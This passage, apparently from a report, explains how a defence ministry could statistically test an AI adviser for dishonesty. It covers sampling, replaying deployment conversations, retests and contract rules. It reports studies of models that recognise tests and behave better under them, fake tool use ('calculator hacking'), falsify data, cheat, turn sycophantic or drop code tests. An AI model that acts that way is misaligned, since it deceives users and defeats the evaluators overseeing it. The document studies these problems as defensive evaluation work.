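As before, P(x) is request x's share of actual use and d(x) is the chance of a dishonest answer to it. If Q(x) is the request's share of the test, the rate in use is

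sum of P(x) d(x) = sum of [P(x)/Q(x)] × Q(x) d(x) ≤ (largest value of P(x)/Q(x)) × rate in the test

A clean result in 299 cases limits the rate in the test to 1%. If the ministry can show that no request is more than ten times as common in use as in the test, the rate in use is below 10%. If officers make some kinds of request that the test never includes, the largest ratio is infinite and the test sets no limit on the rate for those requests.

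Leaving even a rare kind of request out of the test can make an unacceptable model look like a good one. If the adviser is dishonest in 1% of its answers to the kinds of request that the test covers, and in all of its answers to a missing kind that makes up 2% of use, its overall rate of dishonesty is 2.98%.

Kaur sets three conditions for inferring behaviour in use from a test: its cases must match the distribution of those in real use, there must be enough of them, and good results must extend beyond the particular items, so that the model hasn't merely learned to pass. Kaur compares this with drug trials, where a substitute measure supports a claim about patients' health only if it predicts health in the population that will take the drug. A vendor who offers a clean result from a public benchmark should likewise have to show that the benchmark predicts honesty in staff work.

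### Sampling by mission condition

Even a test that matches the operational profile can miss a serious problem, because it measures an average. A model with an overall rate of 1% might answer dishonestly 10% of the time in one tenth of its use and never in the rest. This model passes the 390-question plan about 95% of the time. That result is correct for the average, but the tenth with dishonest answers could be urgent requests during an operation, when officers have the least time to check an answer.

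The easiest remedy is to record the condition of every test case. If the ministry divides use into ten equally common conditions and asks 39 questions in each, the bad condition will produce at least one lie 98% of the time, and the ministry can see whether the lies cluster there. It could also reject any model that gives more than two dishonest responses in a single condition. This rule would catch the model 76% of the time, but on its own it would also fail a model with a 1% dishonesty rate in every condition about 7% of the time.

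The ministry still has to choose the conditions. *Advancing the Test Science of LLM-enabled Systems* (O'Brien, 2025) lists the *factors* that testers of military language models should consider and suggests *levels*, or values, for each. Defence testers often call these levels conditions. The middle column gives some of O'Brien's suggestions, and the last column applies them to the adviser.

| Factor | Possible levels | Example for the adviser |
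|---|---|---|
| User | Expertise, mental workload, time available | A new officer has ten minutes to prepare a briefing |
| Prompt | Jargon, typing errors, false assumptions, requests for forbidden information | An officer assumes that a destroyed bridge is still standing |
| Task | From looking up a fact to summarising and judging | Choosing between two supply routes |
| Documents | Scanned, out of date, contradictory | Two fuel reports disagree |
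| Stored collection | Contains the answer or doesn't | Nobody has filed a report on the airfield |
| Answer | "No", "I don't know", or a synthesis of several sources | The convoy will not arrive on time |

O'Brien explains that training on human approval rewards models for agreeing with people, so honesty tests should include enough prompts where the right answer is "no", where the user has said something false, or where the documents don't contain the answer. The ministry wants to count responses where the adviser knows the bridge is down but goes along with the officer.

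O'Brien warns that testing every combination of factors soon becomes infeasible as factors are added. Six factors with three levels each give 729 combinations, and asking 390 questions for each combination would take more than 284,000 questions. The ministry would do better to pick a few conditions in which lies are likely and dangerous, and let the other factors vary as they do in practice.

The list also doesn't include how common each condition is, which the weights in the calculation depend on. O'Brien describes unscripted "free play" tests, in which testers watch people use the system and label each result with the conditions that applied. With enough of these tests, the ministry could estimate its operational profile.

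### Replaying old conversations with a new model

A developer with millions of users can learn what they are likely to ask from their past conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the five-step method OpenAI used to forecast from such conversations how often a new model would misbehave.

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with an existing model, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
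2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Have an automatic grader count each known kind, and use the counts as the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million de-identified conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models between August 2025 and March 2026. They excluded business accounts and conversations with attached files, among others, so the results describe only part of ChatGPT's use. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, covering both forbidden content, such as hate, and misaligned actions, such as deceiving the user about tools. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their final forecasts before looking at the real rates, but the model was already public by then and they had improved the method since its release.

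They compared the forecasts with OpenAI's existing tests, which use difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave (debug testing, in Zhao's terms). In the forbidden-content categories, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), and the difficult prompts predicted seven (54%). For example, the failure rate on difficult prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1% between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, while the real rate fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies. In three of the six cases that the difficult prompts missed, neither model had failed on any of them, so there was no change from which to predict a direction. Thirteen changes is a small sample, and even if they were independent, 12 correct predictions would be compatible with a true accuracy as low as 64%. Across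 all tracked categories, including misaligned actions, the simulation predicted the direction of such changes correctly 84% of the time.

Forecasts of the rates themselves were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. This is impressive for events that happen a few times in 100,000 replies, but it wouldn't be good enough for the ministry, whose two quality levels differ by a factor of three. The forecasts were off by a factor of 1.75 on average. If a 3% model's rate appeared lower by that factor, the model would pass the 390-question plan about 65% of the time. If a 1% model's rate appeared higher by the same factor, the model would fail about 37% of the time. The errors might be smaller for behaviour as common as 1%, but OpenAI's results don't show whether they are.

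The simulation also did not beat the simple assumption that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score on the planned statistical test was no better. It was closer in eight of the 11 categories whose rates had changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but in only three of the other nine. A ministry buying its first adviser has no previous rate, so it can't use the simpler forecast.

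The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in "calculator hacking", the category most like the ministry's defect. The model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. Although the forecast was poor at estimating how often calculator hacking occurs, the automatic search was better at discovering it. A later check showed that the search would have found the behaviour before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared.

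Tool use is hard to reproduce in a test because a search or a file may return something different the second time, and letting an untested model act on live systems would be dangerous. For OpenAI's own coding agents, Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools' responses. A judge then compared real and simulated runs and tried to pick the real one, so a perfect imitation would be chosen 50% of the time. The judge chose the simulated run 11.6% of the time, and 49.5% when the imitating model could also consult further sources, including the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time and records of past tool responses.

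### A buyer with no past conversations

The ministry has no records of officers using an AI adviser. Public conversations could be a substitute, and Williams and colleagues tested this with 100,000 from WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and in 64% of comparisons the forecasts correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more often. The error would probably be larger for a defence ministry, because users of a free chat service rarely ask about military matters such as convoys.

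A better source would be an exercise in which officers use any available model for their normal work on a secure network. The ministry would have to save each conversation up to the officer's message, the documents and tool results the model could see at that point, the condition, and the officer's unit. It could then replay the saved conversations with every vendor's model. Without the documents, the replay would have the same weakness that caused OpenAI's largest errors.

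The ministry would need far fewer conversations than OpenAI because it wants to distinguish a rate of 1% from a rate of 3%, while OpenAI was counting events that occur a few times in 100,000. The 390-question plan needs one message from each of 390 conversations, preferably spread over many units and weeks so that they don't all concern the same problem.

Requests made in an exercise may still differ from those made in a war, and officers may ask a good adviser things they would not have asked a poor one. Usage also changes over time. In OpenAI's data, the rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more within the life of one model than between successive models, although changes to the system prompt may explain some of this. The ministry should therefore put a date on its profile and compare it with the first months of real use. In the importance-sampling example, if questions about enemy positions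 made up a fifth of requests instead of a tenth, the same test results would give a dishonesty rate of 1.9% instead of 1.2%.

### How recognising a test changes the consumer's risk

A test can use perfectly representative questions and still mislead if the model can tell that it is a test. Suppose the adviser recognises a share r of the test cases, answers all of those honestly, and behaves normally in the rest. If it never mistakes real use for a test, and its lies would otherwise be spread evenly over the test cases, the rate in the test is

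observed rate = (1 − r) × true rate

With r = 70%, a true rate of 3% appears as 0.9%, which is better than the ministry's good level. The table shows how often a model with a true rate of 3% would pass the 390-question plan. It also shows how many questions the ministry would need to restore the agreed risks if it knew r and still allowed seven dishonest responses.

| Test cases recognised | Rate a 3% model shows | Chance that it passes 390 questions | Questions needed if r is known |
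|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 10% | 390 |
| 10% | 2.7% | 17% | about 430 |
| 30% | 2.1% | 43% | about 560 |
| 50% | 1.5% | 77% | about 780 |
| 70% | 0.9% | 97% | about 1,310 |
| 90% | 0.3% | over 99.9% | about 3,920 |

The correction is to design the test around smaller rates. If r is 70%, the good model's 1% appears as 0.3% and the unacceptable model's 3% as 0.9%. The ratio between them is unchanged, but the test needs more than three times as many questions to collect the same number of lies.

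The correction is fair to the vendor only if r is right for the model being tested. Suppose the ministry uses the 1,310-question plan on a 1% model that doesn't recognise tests. The model would give about 13 dishonest responses and fail about 95% of the time, because the plan corrects for an improvement under testing that this model doesn't show.

If the ministry doesn't know r, no number of questions will help. A model that gives no dishonest responses in a million test cases may be honest, or it may have recognised all of them. Kaur argues that if a model adopts a single policy whenever it infers that it is under test, that policy produces everything the testers see, so combining more kinds of evidence can't give them more information than the policy reveals. The ministry could design a plan with only an upper limit on r, but it would have to get that limit from something other than the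 answers it is counting.

### Measured rates of recognition

Recent measurements use different definitions of recognition, and their results vary widely. The GPT-5.2 figures below come from Williams and colleagues. The figures for newer OpenAI models come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which includes the evaluation company Apollo Research's tests for strategic deception and sabotage. The Claude figure comes from Anthropic's system card, as reported in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026).

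| Model | Cases | What the testers measured | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Ordinary ChatGPT conversations | The model, asked directly, classifies the record as a test | 5.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | Conventional tests | The same | 98.9–100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Simulated coding work | Its reasoning shows awareness of a test | 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Simulated coding work | The same | 9.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's tests, very high reasoning effort | It states awareness in its reasoning | 41.1% |
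| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's tests, maximum reasoning effort | The same | 50.6% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic's behaviour audits | Internal readings link awareness to a choice | 43% |

None of these shares can simply replace r in the formula. When asked, a model can recognise nearly every conventional test, often from obvious signs such as exam-style questions, but it may not think about being tested while working. In the alignment tests of GPT-5.2, between 1.2% and 26.8% of samples included explicit reasoning about being evaluated for alignment. Counting only stated awareness can also underestimate actual awareness. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that awareness in its Mythos 5 model was significant and "not always verbalized".

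A model may also notice a test and behave no differently. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models' statements about being tested had little effect on what they did, and Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test and acting on the recognition are separate abilities. The 43% for Claude Mythos 5.2 comes closest to what the formula needs, because it counts only cases where awareness seems to have shaped a choice. If awareness had turned lies into honest answers in all of those cases, a model that lies 3% of the time would show a rate of 1.7% and pass about 65% of the time. But cheema complains that Anthropic doesn't say in which direction the behaviour changed, or by how much.

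The ministry could try to measure the effect by running the same cases twice, once with a statement that they are a test and once without. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that adding such a statement reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating in one environment from 34% of runs to 7%, but reduced that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. If dishonesty fell in the same proportions, a 3% model that behaved like Fable 5.2 would pass the 390-question plan more than 99% of the time when told about the test, and one that behaved like Fable 5.1 would pass about 15% of the time. The author calls the result very tentative, and it covers a single environment, but it suggests that a ministry can't carry over an estimate of r from one version of a model to the next.

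A difference between the two runs is good evidence that recognition matters. Finding no difference is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the model may have recognised the test both times. Testers can go further if they have access to the model's internals. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during the test as it did with real users. A buyer would have to secure access to the internals in the contract.

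The measured rate of recognition also depends on the method. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark for this ability, found that changing the model that produced the comparison conversations could change the ranking of the tested models. Prompts that brought out the ability well in one model worked hardly better than chance in others.

Some evaluators have concluded that they can't reach a result when a model often recognises tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment of a leading model for this reason. In one of Apollo's simulated tasks, GPT-6 Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%, a rate that would pass the ministry's plan almost every time. Apollo nevertheless said that, given the model's high awareness of being tested and the short testing period, the low rates of misbehaviour it found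 were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment. The ministry's contract should likewise allow an "inconclusive" result that doesn't count as a pass.

Recognising a test can also make a model look worse. OpenAI notes that a model may act carelessly because it believes it is in a toy environment. In the same system card, the UK's AI Security Institute reports that GPT-6 Astra took malicious actions in simulated cybersecurity exercises, often while considering that they might be simulated. The institute couldn't yet say how much this suspicion had influenced the model's actions. If a model lies only when it thinks nothing is at stake, the test overstates how often it lies in real use and raises the producer's risk.

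Making the test more like real use is the most promising remedy. Williams and colleagues found that replayed conversations produced signs of test awareness at rates within a factor of 2.6 of those in real conversations, on all three of their measures. The gap was wider for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks and found signs of awareness in 9.6% of Astra's runs, against 0.76% in the original traffic, though other models had produced that traffic. Astra took seriously misaligned actions in 34 runs, 53% fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol's 73. When OpenAI dropped the tasks where either model's reasoning showed awareness, the reduction was about 57%, so stated awareness doesn't explain Astra's better result, though unstated awareness still could.

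### Keeping the test questions secret

A ministry that keeps its questions secret prevents a model from learning or looking up the answers, though this may not solve all the problems above. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that some answers to BrowseComp, which tests whether a model can find obscure information on the web, had leaked into papers, blog posts and code repositories, where a model taking the test could come across them. In some cases Claude Opus 4.6 also worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers. Honesty tests can leak too, and a vendor who knows the questions can train a model to answer those honestly while learning little about how honest it is on others.

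In July 2026 the US agency NIST (2026) announced its Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation, which runs developers' models on unpublished data that the developers cannot access. The programme could not yet test the ministry's adviser, because its first three tasks all involve analysing images, in quantum science, genomics and public safety. According to its road map, the programme launched with results from one model. NIST plans to add hundreds of tasks and enough security for controlled but unclassified data, which would still exclude classified staff work.

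A model can recognise a test by its form even when the questions are secret. The conventional tests that GPT-5.2 identified at least 98.9% of the time included public sets and two private OpenAI sets, one of questions and one of coding tasks. Secrecy also doesn't make the questions representative, and it makes a poor choice of questions harder for outsiders to notice.

The ministry can reduce that last problem by keeping only the questions secret. Before the test, it could publish the operational profile, the definitions and the rule for drawing cases, so that the vendor can object if, say, half the questions would be about enemy positions. An independent reviewer with the right clearance could then check that the secret questions follow the published rule.

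## Retests, several thresholds and new versions

A vendor whose model fails the 390-question plan will probably want to try again. The plan's 10% consumer's risk covers a single attempt. If the ministry draws fresh questions each time, a model with a 3% dishonesty rate has a 0.9^5, or 59%, chance of failing five attempts in a row, and so a 41% chance of passing at least once.

| True dishonesty rate | Passes in one attempt | At least once in three | At least once in five |
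|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95.5% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 2% | 48.0% | 85.9% | 96.2% |
| 3% | 10.0% | 27.1% | 41.0% |
| 4% | 1.1% | 3.4% | 5.6% |

Extra attempts mostly help vendors of mediocre and bad models, because a good model nearly always passes without them.

### Repairs, second draws and private selection

How much a later pass is worth depends on what the vendor did after the failure. Suppose it did nothing, and the same model gives 14 dishonest responses in the first 390 and seven in the next 390. It has passed the second test, but the ministry now has 780 responses from one model, 21 of them dishonest. That result is about 2,000 times as probable from a 3% model as from a 1% model. Ignoring the first 390 responses throws away the evidence against the model. (A sequential test can also carry on after a poor start, but it keeps counting the early failures.)

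A real repair is different because it produces a new lot. In the 1963 version of MIL-STD-105, the Department of Defense allowed a supplier to resubmit a rejected lot only after re-examining every unit and removing or correcting the defective ones. *MIL-DTL-642E*, a US military product specification, also requires stricter inspection of resubmitted lots. The contractor must disclose the earlier rejection and keep those lots separate from new ones.

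An AI vendor can't remove bad answers individually, so it has to retrain the model or change something around it, and the change may not work. Suppose half of all submitted models give bad answers 1% of the time and the other half 3% of the time. A model that fails the 390-question plan then has a 95% chance of being a 3% model. If the vendor resubmits it unchanged and it passes, it still has a 68% chance of being a 3% model. If the vendor first attempts a repair, and such repairs bring a 3% model down to 1% half the time, a model that passes has a 9% chance of being a 3% model.

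The ministry therefore has good reason to ask what caused the failure and what the vendor changed. It can tell the vendor which kinds of request produced lies, but it should stop using any test question it reveals.

Vendors can also make many attempts before the buyer sees any of them. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few companies could test many versions privately on the voting site Chatbot Arena and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. To measure the effect of selection alone, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance easily explains the gap, and a company that could hide the lower score would gain 17 points without improving the model.

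The effect on a dishonesty test would be larger. If a vendor privately ran the 390-question plan on 27 versions, each with a true dishonesty rate of 3%, there would be a 94% chance that at least one passed. The best version would most likely give five or six dishonest responses, an observed rate of about 1.4%.

That version still passes only 10% of the time if the ministry tests it on fresh questions. Private selection misleads a buyer who relies on the vendor's own result or lets the vendor enter all 27 versions in the official test. Otherwise it is harmless, and if the versions really differ, choosing the best one is good practice. The ministry should make the vendor name one version before anyone draws the questions. Singh and colleagues recommend that Chatbot Arena publish every result and limit the number of private versions, for example to three at a time.

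### Several requirements at once

Retests make a bad model more likely to pass. A good model is more likely to fail when a contract adds requirements, because it must meet all of them. If a contract has ten independent requirements, each with a producer's risk of 5%, a model exactly at the AQL on all of them passes with probability 0.95^10, or about 60%, and fails about 40% of the time.

The buyer does not need to correct for running several tests. A model that is unacceptable on one requirement passes that requirement's test at most 10% of the time, and the other nine tests can only reduce its chances of acceptance. Berger (1980) showed that testing each requirement separately and accepting the model only if it passes every test gives exactly the chosen consumer's risk and keeps the producer's risk as low as possible, though that risk can still be high.

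One way to protect the vendor is to divide the total producer's risk among the ten tests, about 0.5% each. The ministry must then either ask more questions or accept a higher consumer's risk. Another way is to rank the requirements by severity. In the last row of the table, a model must pass the three most serious requirements but may fail one of the other seven.

| Rule for ten requirements | Questions for each | A model at 1% on all ten fails | A model at 3% on one and 1% on the rest passes |
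|---|---|---|---|
| Pass all ten, seven defects allowed in each | 390 | 37% | 7% |
| Pass all ten, ten defects allowed in each | 390 | 2% | 37% |
| Pass all ten, 14 defects allowed in each | 668 | 4% | 10% |
| Pass the three most serious and at least six others, seven defects allowed in each | 390 | 16% | 9% if the bad one is serious, 68% if not |

Ranking the requirements takes no extra questions, but the ministry gives up most of its protection on the minor ones. That seems a good trade if the minor requirements include not falsely claiming to have enjoyed a report. The 2003 edition of Z1.4 similarly allows a low AQL for the most serious group of defects and higher AQLs for the rest. Under the strictest rule, with 390 questions per test, a vendor needs a failure rate of about two thirds of 1% on every requirement to pass all ten tests 95% of the time.

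These figures assume separate questions for each requirement. If the testers judge the same responses against all ten, a model's failures will tend to coincide, and a good model will fail less often than the table suggests.

When a product must meet several separate specifications, the same overall defect rate can also lead to different probabilities of acceptance, as Danziger worked out in 1988. Suppose 10% of a model's responses are dishonest. If the lies are spread evenly over ten categories, each with its own 1% limit and 390-question test, the model passes 63% of the time. If they are all in one category, it almost never passes. A ministry that cares about the total should also set a limit on it.

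### Switching between normal, tightened and reduced inspection

Factories deliver lot after lot, and MIL-STD-105 uses the results from past lots to decide how strictly to inspect the next one. These *switching rules* are essential to the scheme. The 2003 edition of Z1.4 states that the AQL has meaning only when a buyer uses them, and CQE Academy, a training site for quality engineers, warns that many people skip them. Inspection starts at the normal level. The Department of Defense set these triggers in 1989:

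| Change | Trigger |
|---|---|
| Normal to tightened | Two lots fail out of five or fewer in a row |
| Tightened to normal | Five lots in a row pass |
| Normal to reduced | The last ten lots (sometimes more) all passed, their samples had no more defects in total than a tabulated limit, production is steady, and reduced inspection is considered desirable |
| Reduced to normal | One lot fails, a sample falls between the acceptance and rejection numbers, production becomes irregular, or other conditions justify it |
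| Tightened to a complete stop | Five lots fail in total during one spell of tightened inspection |

Resubmitted lots don't count under the switching rules, which apply separately to each class of defect. After a stop, inspection resumes at the tightened level, and only once the supplier has taken corrective action. Under the 1963 version, inspection stopped instead once ten lots in a row had stayed on tightened inspection. Z1.4 changed the stopping rule again in 2003. Under the international standard, a running score must reach 30 before reduced inspection can begin, according to SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)*.

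Tightened inspection usually keeps the sample size and lowers the acceptance number. For the plan with 80 items, the limit drops from two defects to one, and a lot with 3% defective items then has a 30% chance of passing instead of 57%. Reduced inspection uses a smaller sample, here 32 items, and such a lot passes about 93% of the time.

The rules also react slowly. If a supplier on normal inspection slips to 3%, the 80-item plan takes about five lots on average to trigger tightened inspection, and it accepts more than half of the lots in the meantime. That delay may be tolerable for a factory that ships every day, but OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in the model's first year. At that pace, a buyer who treated each update as a lot would take about a year to move to tightened inspection.

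MIL-STD-1916 has a rule that would suit AI better. A supplier returns to normal inspection only after five lots have been accepted and it has corrected the cause of the defects. For reduced inspection, the government must also be satisfied with the supplier's quality system.

### Skip-lot sampling

A buyer with a very good supplier can leave some lots untested. Harold Dodge introduced this method, skip-lot sampling, in 1955, according to *Skip-Lot Sampling* (1990). In the common version, SkSP-2, an inspector tests every lot until i lots in a row have passed, then tests each later lot with probability f. After any failure, the inspector goes back to testing every lot. ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2005) reserves skip-lot sampling for high-quality products from suppliers with effective quality controls.

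In *Confidence-Based Skip-Lot Sampling*, Boarnet and Powell (2025) simulated the method for small-calibre ammunition, which the US Army now samples from every lot. The table shows their results for i = 6 and f = 0.1.

| Quality over time | Reduction in testing | Bad lots accepted when testing every lot | Bad lots accepted with skipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable and good | 87% | none to accept | none to accept |
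| Drifting, with some random variation | 37% | 16% | 20% |
| Varying erratically from lot to lot | 70% | 30% | 80% |

Skipping tests loses little in a perfectly stable process because, by Mood's theorem, a lot's sample gives no information about the rest of that lot. When quality varies erratically, recent passes are a poor guide to the next lot. Boarnet and Powell also tried their own method, which gives older results less weight and bases the frequency of testing on a risk limit set by the customer. It worked well when quality drifted but accepted 71% to 85% of the bad lots when quality was erratic. They advise against any form of skipping if even a small increase in accepted bad lots could seriously harm the user.

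### Whether a new version is the next lot

The Department of Defense based its scheme on lots made "in a stable environment", with each lot made under essentially the same conditions. Successive model versions would count as successive lots only if the old version's results were a good guide to the new one's.

A specific habit can change completely between versions of a model, although the evidence here is about coding rather than honesty. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) compared how successive Claude models handled code that came with its own tests. Claude Opus 4, 4.1 and 4.5 all dropped the tests from Rust programs, but Opus 4.6 kept all 28. In the smaller Haiku series, version 3 kept every test in a Python task, version 3.5 kept none, and version 4.5 kept them all again. A buyer who had relied on the consistent results from the earlier Opus models would have been wrong about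 Opus 4.6, and the Haiku series looks like the erratic case in the skip-lot simulation.

A small update can change honesty-related behaviour too. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that it expected to be fairly subtle, but that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, or too eager to please the user. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but may have combined to cause the problem. Standard evaluations and a small user trial had looked good, although some expert testers felt something was slightly off. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, so running them on more cases wouldn't have helped.

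A model's behaviour may change even when its name stays the same. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that code written by Claude Sonnet 4 for a database task passed every test one day and failed a security check the next. The paper suggests that the provider silently changed the model, but language models' answers vary at random, so one failure is weak evidence of such a change.

Some kinds of update seem safer than others. In a pilot of *Alteron* (2026), a tool that compares versions of text classifiers, three updates produced 16 flagged regressions. Only one of the 16 came from quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory. This is encouraging, but the pilot included only one quantized model.

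This evidence suggests that a retrained model should count as a new lot from a process that may have changed. The ministry shouldn't use switching rules or skip-lot sampling to test retrained versions less.

### How much testing an update needs

For a minor update, the sample size can depend on how likely the update is to make the model unacceptable. The ministry can keep its earlier targets, so that no more than 2% of the updates it accepts are bad and the producer's risk stays at 5%.

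| Chance, before testing, that the update is bad | Highest consumer's risk | Questions | Dishonest responses allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36.8% | 181 | 4 |
| 20% | 7.8% | 449 | 8 |
| 50% | 1.9% | about 670 | 11 |

A ministry that trusts an update can thus cut its test from 390 questions to 181, but if it is wrong to trust the update, a 3% model passes more than a third of the time. A vendor's record alone can't justify that much trust. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of its updates are bad, a vendor would need 59 good updates of the same kind in a row, which would take about 12 years at GPT-4o's early pace.

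The vendor has to justify a small sample mainly by what changed between versions. It should show that it did no new training, identify every component that differs, and show that the old and new versions receive almost identical verdicts on the same fixed set of questions. Quantizing the model or adding similar documents to the adviser's files might qualify. New training of any kind, a different underlying model, new instructions about how to answer, or a new group of users should require the full plan.

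*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends automatically rerunning a fixed set of tests whenever the model version, the prompt templates or the method of ranking retrieved documents changes, or the documents change substantially. O'Brien likewise advises defence testers to hold a system fixed during a test and repeat the test as the system is updated. A fixed set of tests is good for detecting differences between versions because both answer the same questions, but it is a poor basis for acceptance because a vendor that sees it repeatedly can train for it.

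When every update is tested, a bad model that passes once has to pass again at the next update, which is an advantage that retests lack. A 3% model passes two full tests in a row only 1% of the time.

### A retest rule for the contract

The ministry can allow retests and still keep the total consumer's risk at 10% if it makes every attempt harder to pass. For three attempts, each with consumer's risk b, a bad model fails all three with probability (1 − b)^3. Setting this equal to 0.9 gives b = 1 − 0.9^(1/3), or about 3.45%. The smallest plan that meets this limit and keeps the producer's risk at or below 5% has 588 questions and allows ten dishonest responses. The contract could say:

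> 1. The vendor may make at most three attempts. Every test that begins counts as an attempt, even if the vendor renames the version or withdraws it.
> 2. Before each attempt, the vendor shall freeze the version to be tested and disclose all earlier rejections. After a rejection, it shall also state the cause and what it has changed. It may not resubmit an unchanged model.
> 3. For each attempt, the ministry shall draw 588 new questions. It shall accept the model if ten or fewer responses are dishonest, and reject it otherwise.
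> 4. After three rejections, the vendor may not submit another model under this contract.

A model at 3% passes each attempt 3.42% of the time, so even if none of the vendor's repairs works, its chance of passing at least one of three attempts is 1 − 0.9658^3, or 9.9%. A model at 1% fails an attempt 3.7% of the time, and its vendor would then have to change a model that had nothing wrong with it.

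The stricter plan has to apply from the first attempt, because one attempt under the 390-question plan would use up the whole 10% allowed for consumer's risk. The stricter plan requires about 200 more questions per attempt. If the ministry kept 390 questions and lowered the acceptance number to five, the total consumer's risk would be only 6.7%, but a good model would fail each attempt 20% of the time.

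## Who bears the loss in a defence purchase

The ministry and the vendor agree on the two risks, but a wrong decision also harms many other people. When the test rejects a good adviser, the vendor loses a sale and the force goes without a useful tool. When it accepts a bad one, the ministry loses what it spent on the adviser and on replacing it. The worst harm falls on officers who act on false answers, the troops they command, and civilians who live with the results, none of whom chose 3% as the unacceptable rate or 10% as the consumer's risk.

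### Whether the purchasing office is the consumer

In a defence purchase, the office that signs the contract acts as the consumer. This makes sense because the office writes the requirement, pays the bill and can refuse delivery, and because a vendor needs one counterpart with the authority to agree terms. The arrangement is much older than AI. Gunners relied on ordnance officers to negotiate the sampling plans for their shells.

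However, the purchasing office may not weigh the gunners' losses as the gunners would. A late delivery is easy to notice and to blame on the office, while a false answer may do its damage years later in another command, where nobody traces it to the adviser. Orders from above can make the imbalance worse. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) quotes a January 2026 memorandum in which US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Hegseth also told the department to treat the ability to deploy vendors' latest models within 30 days of public release as a primary procurement criterion.

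The harm from a wrong acceptance also depends on how far officers trust the adviser, which the purchasing office doesn't control. If an adviser lies in 3% of its answers and officers catch 80% of the lies, they act on a lie 0.6% of the time. If another adviser lies in 1% of its answers and officers catch none of the lies, they act on a lie 1% of the time, so the more honest model does more harm. Passing an official test could also make officers check less. The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, has asked for tests that address part of this problem. It wants to know whether people and AI working together get better results than either alone, according to Military Times' *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (2026).

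The office can still be named as the consumer, since somebody has to sign. But before it approaches vendors, it should have the commanders whose officers will use the adviser agree in writing to the RQL and the consumer's risk. Nobody can get the same agreement from civilians, which is a reason to publish the figures where secrecy allows.

### Two plans with the same consumer's risk

The consumer's risk is a poor guide to who gains from a test. Of the two plans calculated earlier, the first uses 76 questions and allows no dishonest responses, while the second uses 390 and allows seven. Both pass a model with a 3% dishonesty rate about 10% of the time, but a model with a 1% rate fails the first 53% of the time and the second only 4.5%.

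To put this in money, suppose that a fifth of candidate models have a 3% dishonesty rate and the rest have a 1% rate. A wrong acceptance costs $50 million, a wrong rejection costs $5 million, and each graded case costs $200. The expected loss per candidate is then

0.2 × beta × $50 million + 0.8 × alpha × $5 million + n × $200

The table applies this to both plans and to a much larger one (amounts are rounded, so some columns are off by $0.01 million).

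| Expected loss per candidate | 76 cases, none allowed | 390 cases, seven allowed | 1,000 cases, 17 allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong acceptances | $0.99 million | $1.00 million | $0.07 million |
| Wrong rejections | $2.14 million | $0.18 million | $0.06 million |
| Grading | $0.02 million | $0.08 million | $0.20 million |
| Total | $3.14 million | $1.26 million | $0.32 million |

Increasing the test from 76 cases to 390 costs $62,800 and avoids about $1.96 million in losses from wrong rejections, so the extra 314 cases would be worth buying even at $6,000 each. They don't reduce losses from wrong acceptances. For a single candidate, they therefore protect the vendor and the force that wanted the tool, but not the people a bad adviser would harm.

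An official who cares most about speed should also want the longer test, because the short one rejects more than half of the good models. If losing a good tool and buying a bad one each cost $50 million, the expected loss would be $22.4 million with 76 cases and $2.9 million with 390. An expert who grades ten cases an hour would need about four working days for the extra 314, which fits easily into 30 days.

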